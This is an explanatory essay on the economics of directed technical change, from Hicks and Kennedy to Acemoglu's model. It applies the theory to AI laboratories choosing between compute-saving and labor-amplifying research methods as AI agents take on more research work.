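# Price effect versus market-size effect in directing automated AI research

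## The choice facing a laboratory with many AI researchers and few chips

Economists who study directed technical change try to explain why inventors improve one input to production rather than another. The same question now arises in AI laboratories because AI systems do part of the research that produces their successors. Suppose a laboratory's research labor (the thinking, coding and judgement that go into AI research) rises tenfold because AI models begin to do work that only its staff could do before, while its stock of chips stays the same. The laboratory must then decide what the new researchers should work on.

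The laboratory could look for compute-saving methods, which get the same research result from less chip time, or labor-amplifying methods, which get more research work from each unit of research labor. Chips are now the scarce input, so saving an hour of chip time is worth more than it was before the laboratory added the AI researchers. Economists call this pull toward the scarce input the price effect. But an improvement to the researchers now applies to ten times as much research labor, which creates a pull toward the abundant input, called the market-size effect. Both effects act at once, and which is stronger depends on how well research labor can substitute for compute.

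### What AI research consumes

Research labor counts as one input here, whether people or AI systems supply it. Research also uses two kinds of compute, or chip time. Experimental compute is used for trial training runs and tests. A researcher with an idea for a better training recipe can rarely tell by reasoning alone whether it works, so she trains one model with the change and one without it and compares them. Inference compute is used to run models that are already trained, including models that work as researchers.

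In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model human labor, AI capabilities, experimental compute and inference compute as separate inputs to better algorithms. Those algorithms combine with data and the compute for the main training run to produce the next model. Any of the inputs can become a bottleneck if the others cannot replace it. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026), an account of how its researchers work, describes compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

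AI researchers run on chips, so a laboratory can get ten times the research labor from the same stock of chips only if its models do more work per chip-hour or it diverts chips from another use. The simplest starting point is to ignore this competition for chips and use "compute" to mean only experimental compute.

### One method of each kind

A laboratory can save compute by predicting the results of a large training run from small ones. Researchers train a few models of increasing size with the same recipe and plot each model's error against the compute used to train it. On logarithmic axes the points often lie close to a straight line, which the researchers extend to the size of the model they plan to build. Suppose the small runs take 0.01, 0.1 and 1 percent of the compute of the large one. Assessing a recipe then takes about 1.1 percent of the compute of a full run, so the laboratory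 can compare about ninety recipes with the compute needed to train one large model. However, the recipe that does best at small scale may not do best at large scale, so the laboratory may choose the wrong one. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) includes such extrapolation among the things a laboratory could do with abundant research labor and few chips, along with designing better experiments and stopping unpromising ones early.

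Better coordination of many agents is a labor-amplifying method. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code editor. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, points out that two research teams that do the same work produce only one useful result, since a second copy of a blueprint is worth nothing. Ten times as many agents therefore help only if someone can divide the research into different useful tasks and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools that do this "parallelization technology" and gives the example of Anthropic's agent teams, software that lets many agents work on one project. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the raw inputs and the amount of input that current coordination tools can absorb.

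AI agents have an advantage over people because new copies can start with identical knowledge and read each other's experiment logs without a training period. But they also tend to share biases, so a hundred of them may overlook the same thing. Trammell proposes measuring these effects by giving larger and larger groups of agents a fixed problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and finding the group size at which extra agents mostly duplicate work. If researchers then improved the coordination tools and repeated the test, the change in that group size would roughly measure the value of a labor-amplifying method.

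Some inventions belong to both classes. Forethought points out that when AI algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. The same gain can let it run more AI researchers. The two classes are best understood as effects that a single invention can have in any proportion.

### The production function

A production function gives the output that follows from each combination of inputs. For a laboratory it is

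R = F(labor, compute),

where R is the rate of research progress. To represent inventions, economists attach a multiplier to each input. Let L be the quantity of research labor, K the quantity of compute, and A_L and A_K their multipliers. A labor-amplifying method raises A_L and a compute-saving method raises A_K. If small-scale prediction lets the laboratory test twice as many ideas per chip-hour, A_K doubles, and the effect on R is the same as if the laboratory had bought as many chips again. Hence the economists' names for the two kinds of method, "labor-augmenting" and "compute-augmenting".

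The form of F that nearly everyone in this debate uses has a constant elasticity of substitution:

R = [a(A_L L)^ρ + (1−a)(A_K K)^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ−1)/σ.

The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of labor relative to compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage change in the ratio of the two inputs a producer uses when their relative price changes by one percent. It differs from the elasticities in Cunningham and colleagues' model, each of which is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent.

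When σ is below one, the inputs are complements, like taxis and drivers. If drivers' wages fall by half, a taxi firm hires few extra drivers, because each needs a car. When σ is above one, the inputs are substitutes, like butter and margarine for a baker who switches to whichever is cheaper. When σ is exactly one, the ratio of quantities changes just enough to offset the change in relative price, so each input's share of spending stays the same. A household that always spends a third of its income on rent, taking a smaller flat when rents go up, treats housing and everything else this way. In the formula, σ = 1 means ρ = 0, and the expression becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, R = (A_L L)^a (A_K K)^(1−a).

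When σ is below one, ρ is negative, and fixed compute puts a ceiling on R however much research labor is added. Forethought calculates this ceiling with a = 0.5. At ρ = −1 (σ = 0.5), unlimited research labor would at most double the starting pace of progress. At ρ = −0.2 (σ ≈ 0.83), the ceiling is 32 times the starting pace. A modest difference in σ therefore changes the ceiling a great deal, and researchers disagree on the value of σ for AI research, including whether it is above or below one.

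### Shadow price and cost share

The shadow price of an input is what one more unit of it would add to output. A laboratory that owns its chips pays no rent on them, but an extra chip-hour still has a shadow price, which is the research it could have supported elsewhere. OpenAI's September account gives an example. In August 2026 the company restricted work on its Astra model for security reasons, and in the following week the chips allocated to Astra-class reinforcement-learning runs fell by 59.2 percent. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2 percent, which offset about 85 percent of the decline. If an extra chip-hour had been worth little, more chips would presumably have sat idle.

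An input's cost share is its price times its quantity, divided by total cost. For a laboratory that produces its research at the lowest possible cost, the cost share also equals the percentage gain in output from one percent more of that input. Because A_K multiplies K in the formula, one percent more A_K brings the same gain as one percent more compute. So the cost share of compute also measures the value of a small compute-saving invention.

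In the tenfold case, both inputs and both multipliers start at 1, a = 0.5, and research labor rises to 10.

| σ | Research output, relative to start | Shadow price of compute, relative to start | Cost share of compute (50% at start) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 91% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 3.2 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 24% |

The shadow price of compute rises in all three cases, so scarcity alone does not determine the direction of research. With σ = 0.5, making compute one percent more productive adds 0.91 percent to research output, while making labor one percent more productive adds 0.09 percent. With σ = 2, the labor improvement adds more, 0.76 percent compared with 0.24 percent for compute.

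The reason is that the size of the price effect depends on σ, while that of the market-size effect does not. Every row has ten times as much labor per unit of compute. At σ = 0.5, the shadow price of compute relative to that of labor rises a hundredfold, which outweighs the tenfold difference in quantity. At σ = 1, both changes are tenfold and cancel. At σ = 2, the relative price rises only about threefold, so the difference in quantity outweighs it. An abundance of researchers therefore favors compute-saving methods when σ is below 1 and labor-amplifying methods when it is above 1. The economist Daron Acemoglu derived the general result. This assumes that a one percent improvement is equally easy to find for either kind of method, which it may well not be.

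Outsiders cannot look up a laboratory's actual cost shares. Cunningham and colleagues list the split of research spending between people, data, experimental compute and inference as one of the biggest unknowns in the field, and they ask AI companies to publish it. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a closely related measure, the share of AI research spending that goes to capital.

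The closest thing to a published valuation comes from a staff survey in the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The company asked researchers what they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. Taken at face value, these answers mean that researchers would rather lose a given fraction of their colleagues than the same fraction of their chips, which suggests that compute was the tighter constraint. The evidence is weak because the trade was hypothetical and both losses are far larger than the single unit a shadow price refers to.

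### How much of the research AI systems did by November 2026

OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of building an automated "research intern", which it defines as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research organization was using 3.1 eight-hour agent-workdays for every human workday. People still set the priorities, judged which ideas to pursue and decided whether to scale up a system. High-level planning was a very small part of the agents' output.

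In the November edition, OpenAI estimated that between March and October the agents' success rate without help rose from 23 to 46 percent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 percent on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs but only 25 percent for writing the code that serves models to users. According to the company's report, as cited in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), some of the rise may come from a change in which tasks researchers delegated.

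According to Infobae, each researcher was by then running 5.7 agent-workdays per calendar day, eleven times the figure for May. This increase resembles the tenfold case but falls short of it in two respects. First, the human researchers were already working in May, so total research labor would have risen only about fivefold even if an agent-workday were worth as much as a human one. Second, OpenAI said in September that its available compute had also grown significantly since 2025.

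Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, instead rates its research work on a six-step scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company reported in September that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude leads when it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform, but Claude did not work fully autonomously in any area the company measured. The ratings should be read with some caution because, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes, Anthropic acknowledges that laboratories have no standard method for such measurements and that using AI systems to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

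People also remained the main source of research ideas, though AI contributed more than before. Infobae reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers, who work on the first and largest stage of training, credited people with every core idea behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one researcher credited it with key insights.

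In November, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It concluded that the company was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). METR also judged that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that the company had redacted exactly what was driving the speedup because the details were commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster. An outsider would need those details to tell how much of the gain came from cheaper experiments and how much from more productive researchers.

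## From Hicks's scarce input to the cost-share rule, 1932 to 1973

The British economist John Hicks observed in *Distribution and Economic Progress*, a chapter of *The Theory of Wages* (1932), that most inventions seemed to save labor. He had trouble finding capital-saving inventions other than wireless, the standard example. He argued that a change in the relative prices of inputs is "itself a spur to invention", and that inventors try to economize on whichever input has become relatively more expensive. Capital in Europe had grown faster than labor for several centuries, so labor had become relatively expensive and inventors had looked for ways to use less of it. Hicks also considered whether labor-saving inventions only attracted more attention because they caused more social friction, or whether the science of the previous two centuries happened to suit machinery, but he thought neither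 explanation was enough.

Hicks called inventions of this kind "induced" and all others "autonomous". He assumed that autonomous inventions favor neither input on balance, so the induced ones would explain why labor-saving inventions predominate.

The same chapter introduced the elasticity of substitution, but Hicks used the term more broadly than later economists do. When an input becomes cheaper, producers can make more of the goods that need a lot of it, adopt known methods that were previously unprofitable, or search for new methods. Hicks counted all three as substitution, whereas σ in a production function describes substitution with the available technology held fixed. An estimate of σ over several decades may therefore be higher than one over a few months, because inventors have had time to respond.

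The Australian economist W. E. G. Salter objected in 1960 that a firm wants to reduce its total costs and does not care which input the saving comes from. If wages double, an invention that saves a thousand dollars of machinery is still worth as much as one that saves a thousand dollars of labor. Explaining why the firm would look for the labor-saving invention requires an account of what it could discover for a given amount of research spending. Binswanger (1972) points out in *Induced Innovation*, a review of the theory, that Hicks had not given one.

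Binswanger describes two ways of filling the gap. In Syed Ahmad's 1966 version, a firm has a fixed research budget and can use it to develop any one of many production processes, which differ in how much labor and capital they use. It develops the process with the lowest total cost at current prices. If wages rise, that process is likely to use less labor, so a firm that cares only about total cost still responds as Hicks expected. Binswanger objects that this account ignores each input's share of the firm's costs, which Charles Kennedy had made central to his 1964 model.

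### Kennedy's frontier

Binswanger illustrates Kennedy's idea with an example. Suppose a technology that cuts labor requirements by 10 percent costs the same to develop as one that cuts capital requirements by 10 percent. If labor makes up 60 percent of costs, the first lowers total cost by about 6 percent and the second by about 4 percent, so every firm chooses the first. This answers Salter, because the firm has no preference for saving labor as such, but gains more from an equal percentage saving on the input it spends more on.

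Kennedy allowed firms to improve both inputs at once. Let g_L be the yearly rate at which a firm improves labor, which is the growth rate of the multiplier A_L, and let g_K be the corresponding rate for capital. (In an AI laboratory, K stands for compute.) With s_L and s_K as the two cost shares and input prices given,

rate of cost reduction = s_L g_L + s_K g_K.

Kennedy assumed that the firm must trade one rate off against the other along an "innovation possibility frontier", a curve that shows the highest g_L the firm can achieve for each g_K. The curve bends outward, so each further increase in one rate means giving up more of the other. The firm chooses the point on the curve where its costs fall fastest.

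A convenient frontier is a quarter circle, g_L² + g_K² = constant. Near any point on it, a small increase in g_L reduces g_K by g_L/g_K times as much. The increase is worth s_L per unit, and the loss is worth s_K × g_L/g_K. The firm has found the best point when these are equal, which gives

g_L/g_K = s_L/s_K.

Suppose the firm could improve either input by 5 percent a year if it ignored the other. With labor at 70 percent of costs and capital at 30 percent, it cuts unit costs the most, by 3.8 percent a year, when it improves labor by 4.6 percent and capital by 2.0 percent. If the shares are reversed, the best rates are reversed too. A firm that kept the old rates after the reversal would cut unit costs by only 2.8 percent a year.

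### Price times quantity

Since cost shares depend on price times quantity, the ratio that sets the direction of research, with w as the price of labor and r as the price of capital, is

s_L/s_K = (w/r) × (L/K).

The price effect works through the relative price w/r, and the market-size effect works through the relative quantity L/K. Hicks had discussed only the relative price as a guide to invention. In the laboratory whose research labor rises tenfold, s_L/s_K drops to one-tenth at σ = 0.5, so on the quarter-circle frontier the laboratory would improve compute ten times as fast as labor. At σ = 2 the ratio rises to 3.2, and it would improve labor 3.2 times as fast as compute.

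Acemoglu (2001), in *Factor Prices and Technical Change*, nevertheless describes the market-size effect as a new force that the literature of the 1960s had missed. He interprets a high labor share in Kennedy's rule in Hicks's terms, as a sign that labor is expensive. But labor's share can also be high because there are many workers, and Binswanger had already noted that Kennedy's version included the quantity of the input to which a saving applies. The economists of the 1960s did lack an explanation of how an inventor would profit from a larger market, which Acemoglu's model later supplied.

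### Why the shares settle down or run away

Research also changes the cost shares that guide it. Kennedy's own model assumed that each technology uses labor and capital in fixed proportions, as Schlicht (2015) notes. Paul Samuelson in 1965, and Drandakis and Phelps (1966), in *A Model of Induced Invention, Growth and Distribution*, applied the rule to an economy in which producers can substitute one input for the other. With the constant-elasticity production function, the cost shares satisfy

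s_L/s_K = [a/(1−a)] × [(A_L L)/(A_K K)]^((σ−1)/σ).

The firm with a labor share of 70 percent and a capital share of 30 percent improves labor about 2.6 percentage points a year faster than capital, so A_L/A_K rises at that rate. If σ is 0.5 and the quantities of labor and capital are fixed, the exponent is −1 and the ratio of the shares falls by 2.6 percent a year. After one year labor's share is 69.4 percent, which gives the firm less reason to favor labor. Labor's share takes about 22 years to reach 60 percent, and it keeps falling until both shares reach 50 percent. The split is even because the quarter circle is symmetric.

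If σ is 2, the exponent is +0.5 and the ratio of the shares rises by 1.3 percent a year. Labor's share is 70.3 percent after one year, so the firm has slightly more reason to favor labor, and each further improvement adds to that reason. If σ is 1, the exponent is zero and the shares stay the same whatever the firm invents.

The difference comes from how far the value of each unit of work falls when labor becomes more productive. When σ is below one, more productive workers soon run short of machines, and the value of each unit of their work falls by more than the amount of work grows. Labor's share of costs therefore shrinks, and the firm turns toward capital. When σ is above one, the extra work can replace machines, so the value of each unit falls by less than the amount of work grows.

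Drandakis and Phelps also let capital accumulate while the number of workers stayed constant. In that case, as Acemoglu explains, the economy reaches a steady state only when all technical progress raises labor's productivity. Capital's contribution can grow because there is more capital or because capital becomes more productive, but with a fixed workforce, labor's contribution can grow only if workers become more productive. The slope of the frontier then determines the final income shares. If the first percentage point of progress on capital would reduce progress on labor by half a point, labor's share settles at two-thirds.

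The same reasoning applies in reverse to a laboratory whose research labor keeps growing faster than its compute. With σ below one, the shares can settle only if compute-saving methods make A_K grow faster than A_L by the same margin each year. If research labor grows too fast for any point on the frontier to offset, compute's share keeps rising toward 100 percent.

Even when σ is below one, the economy may not approach its resting point smoothly. In the full-employment model of *Unemployment and Innovation*, a later working paper published by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, the economy overshoots that point and swings back. When σ is above one, the economy moves toward the resting point only from certain starting positions and moves away from it from all others.

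Economists in the 1960s were interested in this result because it could explain why labor's share of national income seemed so steady. Acemoglu (2003), in *Labor- and Capital-Augmenting Technical Change*, shows that the share had no long-run trend in the United States or France over about eighty years, even though capital per worker rose greatly. He also cites surveys of early estimates that mostly put σ between 0.3 and 0.7, values at which the shares settle. Hicks had earlier concluded from British figures that σ was a little below one, because property's share of home-produced income fell from about 34 percent in 1880 to about 31 percent in 1913 while, he supposed, capital grew faster than labor. These estimates all cover labor and capital in whole economies, so they are weak evidence about research labor and compute.

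### Nordhaus's criticism

William Nordhaus criticized the whole approach in 1973. In Acemoglu's summary, it was unclear who did the research in these models, how they financed it and what price they could charge for the results. The firms in Kennedy's model, for example, take their research budget as given and choose whatever reduces their costs fastest at the moment.

It is hard to replace these firms with ones that maximize profit. Suppose doubling a firm's labor and capital doubles its output. If the firm also doubles A_L and A_K, its output quadruples. In a perfectly competitive market, the firm pays for labor and capital according to what the last unit of each adds to output, and under the production function used here those payments use up all its revenue. Nothing remains to pay for the research that raised A_L and A_K. A model in which firms pay for their own inventions must therefore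 depart from perfect competition, for example with a patent that lets the inventor charge more than the cost of production.

Binswanger points out that neither Kennedy nor Samuelson discussed in detail what determines the frontier's position, although a frontier farther out means faster growth. They also assumed that the frontier stays in place over time, but each discovery changes what researchers can find next. A laboratory may use up the easy ways of saving compute, or one success may make several more possible.

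Nordhaus's criticism about how research is paid for does not apply to an AI laboratory that plans its own research. The laboratory pays its researchers, provides their chips, and uses the resulting methods in its own later work, so no outside inventor has to recover the cost by selling those methods. It can therefore compare the gains from two research projects directly, using shadow prices where it has no market prices. The comparison is more complicated when its AI researchers run on the same chips as its experiments.

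The laboratory's best choice also depends on the shape of the frontier. Suppose labor-amplifying methods are easier to find, so that a laboratory working only on labor could improve it twice as fast as a laboratory working only on compute could improve compute. The best choice on this frontier is g_L/g_K = 4 s_L/s_K. With compute at 70 percent of costs and labor at 30 percent, the laboratory would still improve labor 1.7 times as fast as compute, although the cost shares alone favor compute. If one kind of invention is costly enough, the cost shares hardly matter. Binswanger compares this extreme case to growing bananas in Quebec, which is possible in heated greenhouses but far too expensive to do commercially.

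He did not think real industries were so constrained. Relative prices had moved differently in Japanese and American agriculture, so if prices guide invention, new technology should have saved different inputs in the two countries over the same period. From this comparison and other studies, he concluded that economic conditions influence which inputs new technology saves, but that it was not yet clear how. This evidence does not show the shape of an AI laboratory's frontier.

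Binswanger also wanted a theory that treated research as an investment with returns over many years. Kennedy's rule uses only current cost shares, yet a firm may use an invention long after those shares have changed. William Fellner had suggested in 1961 that firms looked for labor-saving methods partly because they expected wages to keep rising. Similarly, a laboratory that expects to have far more AI researchers next year would have reason to choose its projects by next year's cost shares.

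## Acemoglu's model of the two effects, 1998 to 2010

The share of college graduates in the American labor force rose rapidly in the 1970s, and their pay fell relative to that of other workers, as one would expect when a kind of labor becomes more plentiful. In the 1980s their relative pay rose by more than it had fallen, although graduates were still more numerous than before.

Acemoglu (1998), in *Why Do New Technologies Complement Skills?*, suggested that the larger supply of graduates may have helped to raise their pay. More graduates meant a larger market for technologies that graduates use, so inventors had more reason to develop them. At first the additional graduates had to work with existing technology, and their relative pay fell. As the new technologies arrived, employers wanted more graduates, and relative pay recovered, possibly to a higher level than before.

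New technology has not always favored skilled workers. In the nineteenth century, manufacturers began to assemble firearms, and later clocks, pumps, locks and typewriters, from interchangeable parts. This replaced skilled artisans who had shaped each part with a chisel and file. A theory based on market size can explain this case too, because the number of unskilled workers was growing quickly at the time, but a theory in which technology naturally favors skill cannot.

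### Two goods, each with its own machines

*Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) developed the argument into a general model in which the price effect and the market-size effect oppose each other. *14.452 Economic Growth* (Acemoglu, 2024), a set of MIT lecture notes, derives the model step by step.

The economy has two inputs. Let Z be the number of graduates and L the number of other workers. Each group makes a different good, using machines designed for that group, and firms combine the two goods into a final product. A "machine" can be anything that embodies an invention, including software. If graduates use N_Z different designs and x units of each, they produce

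Y_Z = [1/(1−β)] × N_Z × x^(1−β) × Z^β.

β, which is between 0 and 1, is the share of the good's revenue that goes to the graduates. The rest pays for machines. The equation for the other good has the same form, with N_L and L in place of N_Z and Z.

Anyone who invents a new design receives a permanent patent on it and is the only seller. This answers Nordhaus's complaint that nobody in the models of the 1960s had a way to pay for research. With convenient units, a machine costs 1−β to make and its inventor earns the most by charging a price of 1, which leaves a profit of β on each one. At that price, the producers of the graduates' good buy

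x = p_Z^(1/β) × Z

units of each design, where p_Z is the price of their good. Twice as many graduates need twice as many machines. A higher price for the good also raises sales, because the extra output from equipping each graduate better is worth more. If β is 0.5, doubling the price of the good quadruples sales of each machine.

The inventor's yearly profit is β times this quantity, and with a constant interest rate the value of the patent is the yearly profit divided by that rate. Let V_Z be the value of a patent on a machine for graduates and V_L the value of one on a machine for other workers. Then β and the interest rate cancel as multipliers, and

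V_Z/V_L = (p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) × (Z/L).

The first term on the right is the price effect and the second is the market-size effect.

### What happens to prices

The two terms are connected. When the number of graduates rises, they make more of their good and its price falls. How far it falls depends on how easily firms can replace one good with the other. If ε is the elasticity of substitution between the two goods, the elasticity between the two kinds of worker is

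σ = 1 + (ε−1)β.

With β at two-thirds, an ε of 0.25 gives a σ of 0.5, and an ε of 2.5 gives a σ of 2. The two elasticities are always on the same side of one, so if the goods are substitutes, the workers are too.

Apart from a constant that reflects the weights of the two goods, the price term works out as

(p_Z/p_L)^(1/β) = [(N_Z Z)/(N_L L)]^(−1/σ).

The products N_Z Z and N_L L measure each input after allowing for its technology. N_Z and N_L therefore do the same job as the multipliers A_L and A_K in the laboratory's production function. Substituting the price term into the ratio of patent values gives

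V_Z/V_L = (N_Z/N_L)^(−1/σ) × (Z/L)^((σ−1)/σ).

The exponent on Z/L is 1 − 1/σ. The 1 comes from market size, and the 1/σ subtracted from it comes from prices. If σ is above one, the exponent is positive and more graduates make it more profitable to invent machines for graduates. If σ is below one, the fall in price outweighs the larger number of users, and machines for the other workers become the better investment.

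The exponent on N_Z/N_L is negative whatever the value of σ. Each new machine for graduates makes their good more plentiful and lowers its price, which reduces the profit on every machine that graduates use. If inventors concentrate on one kind of machine, it gradually becomes less profitable, until the two kinds offer the same return. When a new design costs the same amount to develop in either line, this happens at

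N_Z/N_L = (Z/L)^(σ−1),

again apart from a constant.

### The tenfold rise in research labor

In the laboratory version of the model, research labor (L) corresponds to graduates and compute (K) to the other workers. The input ratio is L/K and the technology ratio is A_L/A_K. V_L is now the value of one more labor-amplifying method, and V_K is the value of one more compute-saving method. The table assumes that both inputs start with equal weights and levels, that the two kinds of method cost the same to develop, and that research labor then rises tenfold.

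| σ | Price term | Market-size term | V_L/V_K, at first | A_L/A_K in the long run (1 at start) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.32 | 10 | 3.2 | 10 |

At σ = 0.5, a compute-saving method is at first worth ten times as much as a labor-amplifying one, while at σ = 2 the labor-amplifying method is worth about 3.2 times as much as the compute-saving one.

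In this version of the model, inventors work on only one kind of technology while the two are out of balance. At σ = 0.5, the laboratory would work only on compute-saving methods until the ratio of A_K to A_L was about 3.2 times as large. It would then improve both inputs at the same percentage rate, but still spend 3.2 times as much on compute-saving methods as on the other kind. This is because each new method costs the same regardless of how many already exist, and a one percent increase in the larger stock requires more of them. A laboratory on Kennedy's curved frontier would instead work on both kinds throughout and change the proportions gradually.

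### Why the cost shares come back

The figures 0.1, 1 and 3.2 are also the ratios of labor's cost share to compute's that Kennedy's rule gives for the same three elasticities. In Acemoglu's model, the relative price of the two inputs is

w/r = (p_L/p_K)^(1/β) × (A_L/A_K),

where w is the price of research labor and r that of compute. Multiplying both sides by L/K gives the ratio of the cost shares on the left. On the right it gives the ratio of patent values multiplied by A_L/A_K:

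s_L/s_K = (V_L/V_K) × (A_L/A_K).

Raising A_L by one percent requires new methods equal to one percent of the existing stock, and these are worth one percent of A_L × V_L. The ratio of the cost shares is therefore the relative value of equal percentage improvements, as in Kennedy's model, while V_L/V_K is the relative value of single inventions. The two ratios are equal when A_L equals A_K, as at the start of the example.

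They can differ a great deal later. With σ = 2, the laboratory improves labor until A_L/A_K reaches 10. At that point, one more labor-amplifying method is worth no more than one more compute-saving method, even though labor accounts for 91 percent of costs. Improving labor by one percent is still worth ten times as much as improving compute by one percent, but it takes ten times as many new methods.

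The equation also shows why the model can apply to a laboratory that does not sell its methods or hold patents on them. An inventor in the model receives only part of the value that a machine creates, but that share is the same for both kinds of machine. A laboratory that keeps all the gains from its methods would therefore find the same ratio between the gains from the two kinds.

### Improving an input and favoring it

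Economists distinguish a technology that augments an input from one that is biased toward it. A method is biased toward compute if it raises the value of another chip-hour relative to the value of another hour of research labor. When σ is below one, a compute-augmenting method is biased toward labor.

The reason is the same as for taxis and drivers. If a better experimental design halves the chip time each experiment needs, researchers who had been waiting for chips have more useful work, and an extra hour of their labor becomes more valuable relative to an extra chip-hour. The relative price of labor for given technology is proportional to

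(A_L/A_K)^((σ−1)/σ) × (L/K)^(−1/σ),

and at σ = 0.5 the first exponent is −1. Doubling A_K therefore doubles the price of labor relative to compute. At σ = 2, the exponent is +0.5, and doubling A_K lowers labor's relative price by 29 percent, because the improved chips replace some of the researchers' work.

Acemoglu proves that when an input becomes more abundant, the inventions that follow are always biased toward it, whether σ is above or below one. He calls this weak equilibrium bias and describes it as the market-size effect dominating the price effect. "Biased" here means that the inventions raise the input's relative price, which doesn't always require amplifying its work. When σ is below one, a laboratory with many more AI researchers makes them relatively more valuable by saving compute.

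In the tenfold example at σ = 0.5, labor's relative shadow price initially falls a hundredfold, but the fall shrinks to about 32-fold once the laboratory has raised A_K/A_L by a factor of 3.2. At σ = 2, the initial threefold fall disappears as the laboratory accumulates labor-amplifying methods.

American graduates' relative pay rose above its starting level, which requires a stronger response from technology. In the long run, relative pay is proportional to (Z/L)^(σ−2), so a larger supply of graduates raises their relative pay only if σ is above 2. Most estimates of σ for graduates and other workers are between 1.4 and 2. At 1.4, doubling the relative number of graduates would cut their relative pay by 39 percent at first and by 34 percent after technology had adjusted. The simplest version of the model can therefore explain why graduates' relative pay partly recovered, but at the usual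 estimates, something else must have pushed technology toward skill to produce the whole rise of the 1980s.

### When earlier work makes further work easier

So far a new method has cost the same whatever the laboratory already knows. In practice, discoveries often build on earlier ones of the same kind. A team that has learned to predict large training runs from small ones may find it easier to improve those predictions than to start a new line of work on coordinating agents. Acemoglu calls this state dependence and measures it by δ. In the laboratory's notation, one researcher working on compute-saving methods produces

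η_K × A_K^((1+δ)/2) × A_L^((1−δ)/2)

new methods per period, and one working on labor-amplifying methods produces

η_L × A_L^((1+δ)/2) × A_K^((1−δ)/2).

The constants η_K and η_L measure how easy each kind of method is to find. With δ = 0, past work in either line helps current work in both lines equally. With δ = 1, past work helps only its own line, and each researcher raises that line's multiplier by a constant percentage.

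The laboratory now compares what a researcher can add in each line. Leaving out the constants, the ratio is

(A_L/A_K)^(δ − 1/σ) × (L/K)^((σ−1)/σ).

Improving labor has two effects on the value of doing more of the same. It makes further labor-amplifying methods easier to find, which accounts for the δ in the first exponent, and it lowers the value of each one, which accounts for the −1/σ. If δ is less than 1/σ, the second effect is stronger. A line of work then becomes less attractive as it advances, and the laboratory eventually divides its effort between the two. If δ is greater than 1/σ, success makes the same line more attractive, and in the end all the researchers work on it. The condition for a stable division is therefore

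σ < 1/δ.

When it holds, the long-run ratio A_L/A_K is proportional to (L/K)^((σ−1)/(1−δσ)). The results below are for the tenfold rise in research labor at σ = 0.5, after the laboratory has finished adjusting.

| δ | Growth of A_K relative to A_L | Researchers on compute-saving methods for each one on labor-amplifying methods | Compute's cost share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.2 times | 3.2 | 76% |
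| 0.5 | 4.6 times | 2.2 | 68% |
| 1 | 10 times | 1 | 50% |

More state dependence produces a larger eventual change in technology, but it also lets the laboratory return to a more even division of researchers. With δ = 1, compute-saving methods fully offset the tenfold rise in labor, so the cost shares and the division of researchers both return to their starting values.

This extreme case closely matches the theories of the 1960s. Each researcher raises a multiplier by a constant percentage, so the laboratory compares equal percentage improvements and can decide from the cost shares, as Kennedy's firms did. The stability condition becomes σ < 1, which is also the condition for cost shares to stabilize in the models of Samuelson and of Drandakis and Phelps.

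The difference between a single increase in labor and continuing growth matters for a laboratory that keeps adding AI researchers. Drandakis and Phelps found a steady state for an economy with growing capital and a fixed workforce, but it exists in Acemoglu's model only if δ = 1. On the corresponding path for a laboratory whose research labor grows while its chips do not, all new methods are compute-saving. If δ and σ are both below one, compute-saving methods advance faster than labor-amplifying ones, but not fast enough to keep compute's cost share from rising with each further tenfold increase in research labor, even after the laboratory has had time to adjust.

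When σ is above one, state dependence can greatly enlarge the response. At σ = 1.5, the tenfold rise eventually makes A_L/A_K 3.2 times as large if δ = 0 and 100 times as large if δ = 0.5. At δ = 0.7, the condition fails because σ exceeds 1/δ, which is about 1.43, and the laboratory ends up working on only one kind of method.

Whether a laboratory chooses labor-amplifying or compute-amplifying methods then depends on its initial cost shares. In a laboratory with σ = 2 and δ = 1, where labor makes up 10 percent of costs, a tenfold rise in research labor increases labor's share to 26 percent. A one percent improvement in compute is still worth nearly three times as much as a one percent improvement in labor, so the laboratory works only on compute. As compute improves, its cost share rises and labor's falls. If labor had started at 40 percent of costs, its share would have risen to 68 percent,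 and the laboratory would have worked only on labor-amplifying methods. When σ is above one, more research labor always makes labor-amplifying methods relatively more attractive, but not always enough for the laboratory to choose them.

Acemoglu uses the energy industry as an example. Better solar panels do little to improve coal extraction, so he sets δ at 1, and he assumes that clean and dirty energy are close substitutes. Because fossil fuels began well ahead, inventors keep improving them, and renewable energy may never become competitive without government intervention. But an economy that invested heavily enough in renewables would eventually find it profitable to keep investing in them.

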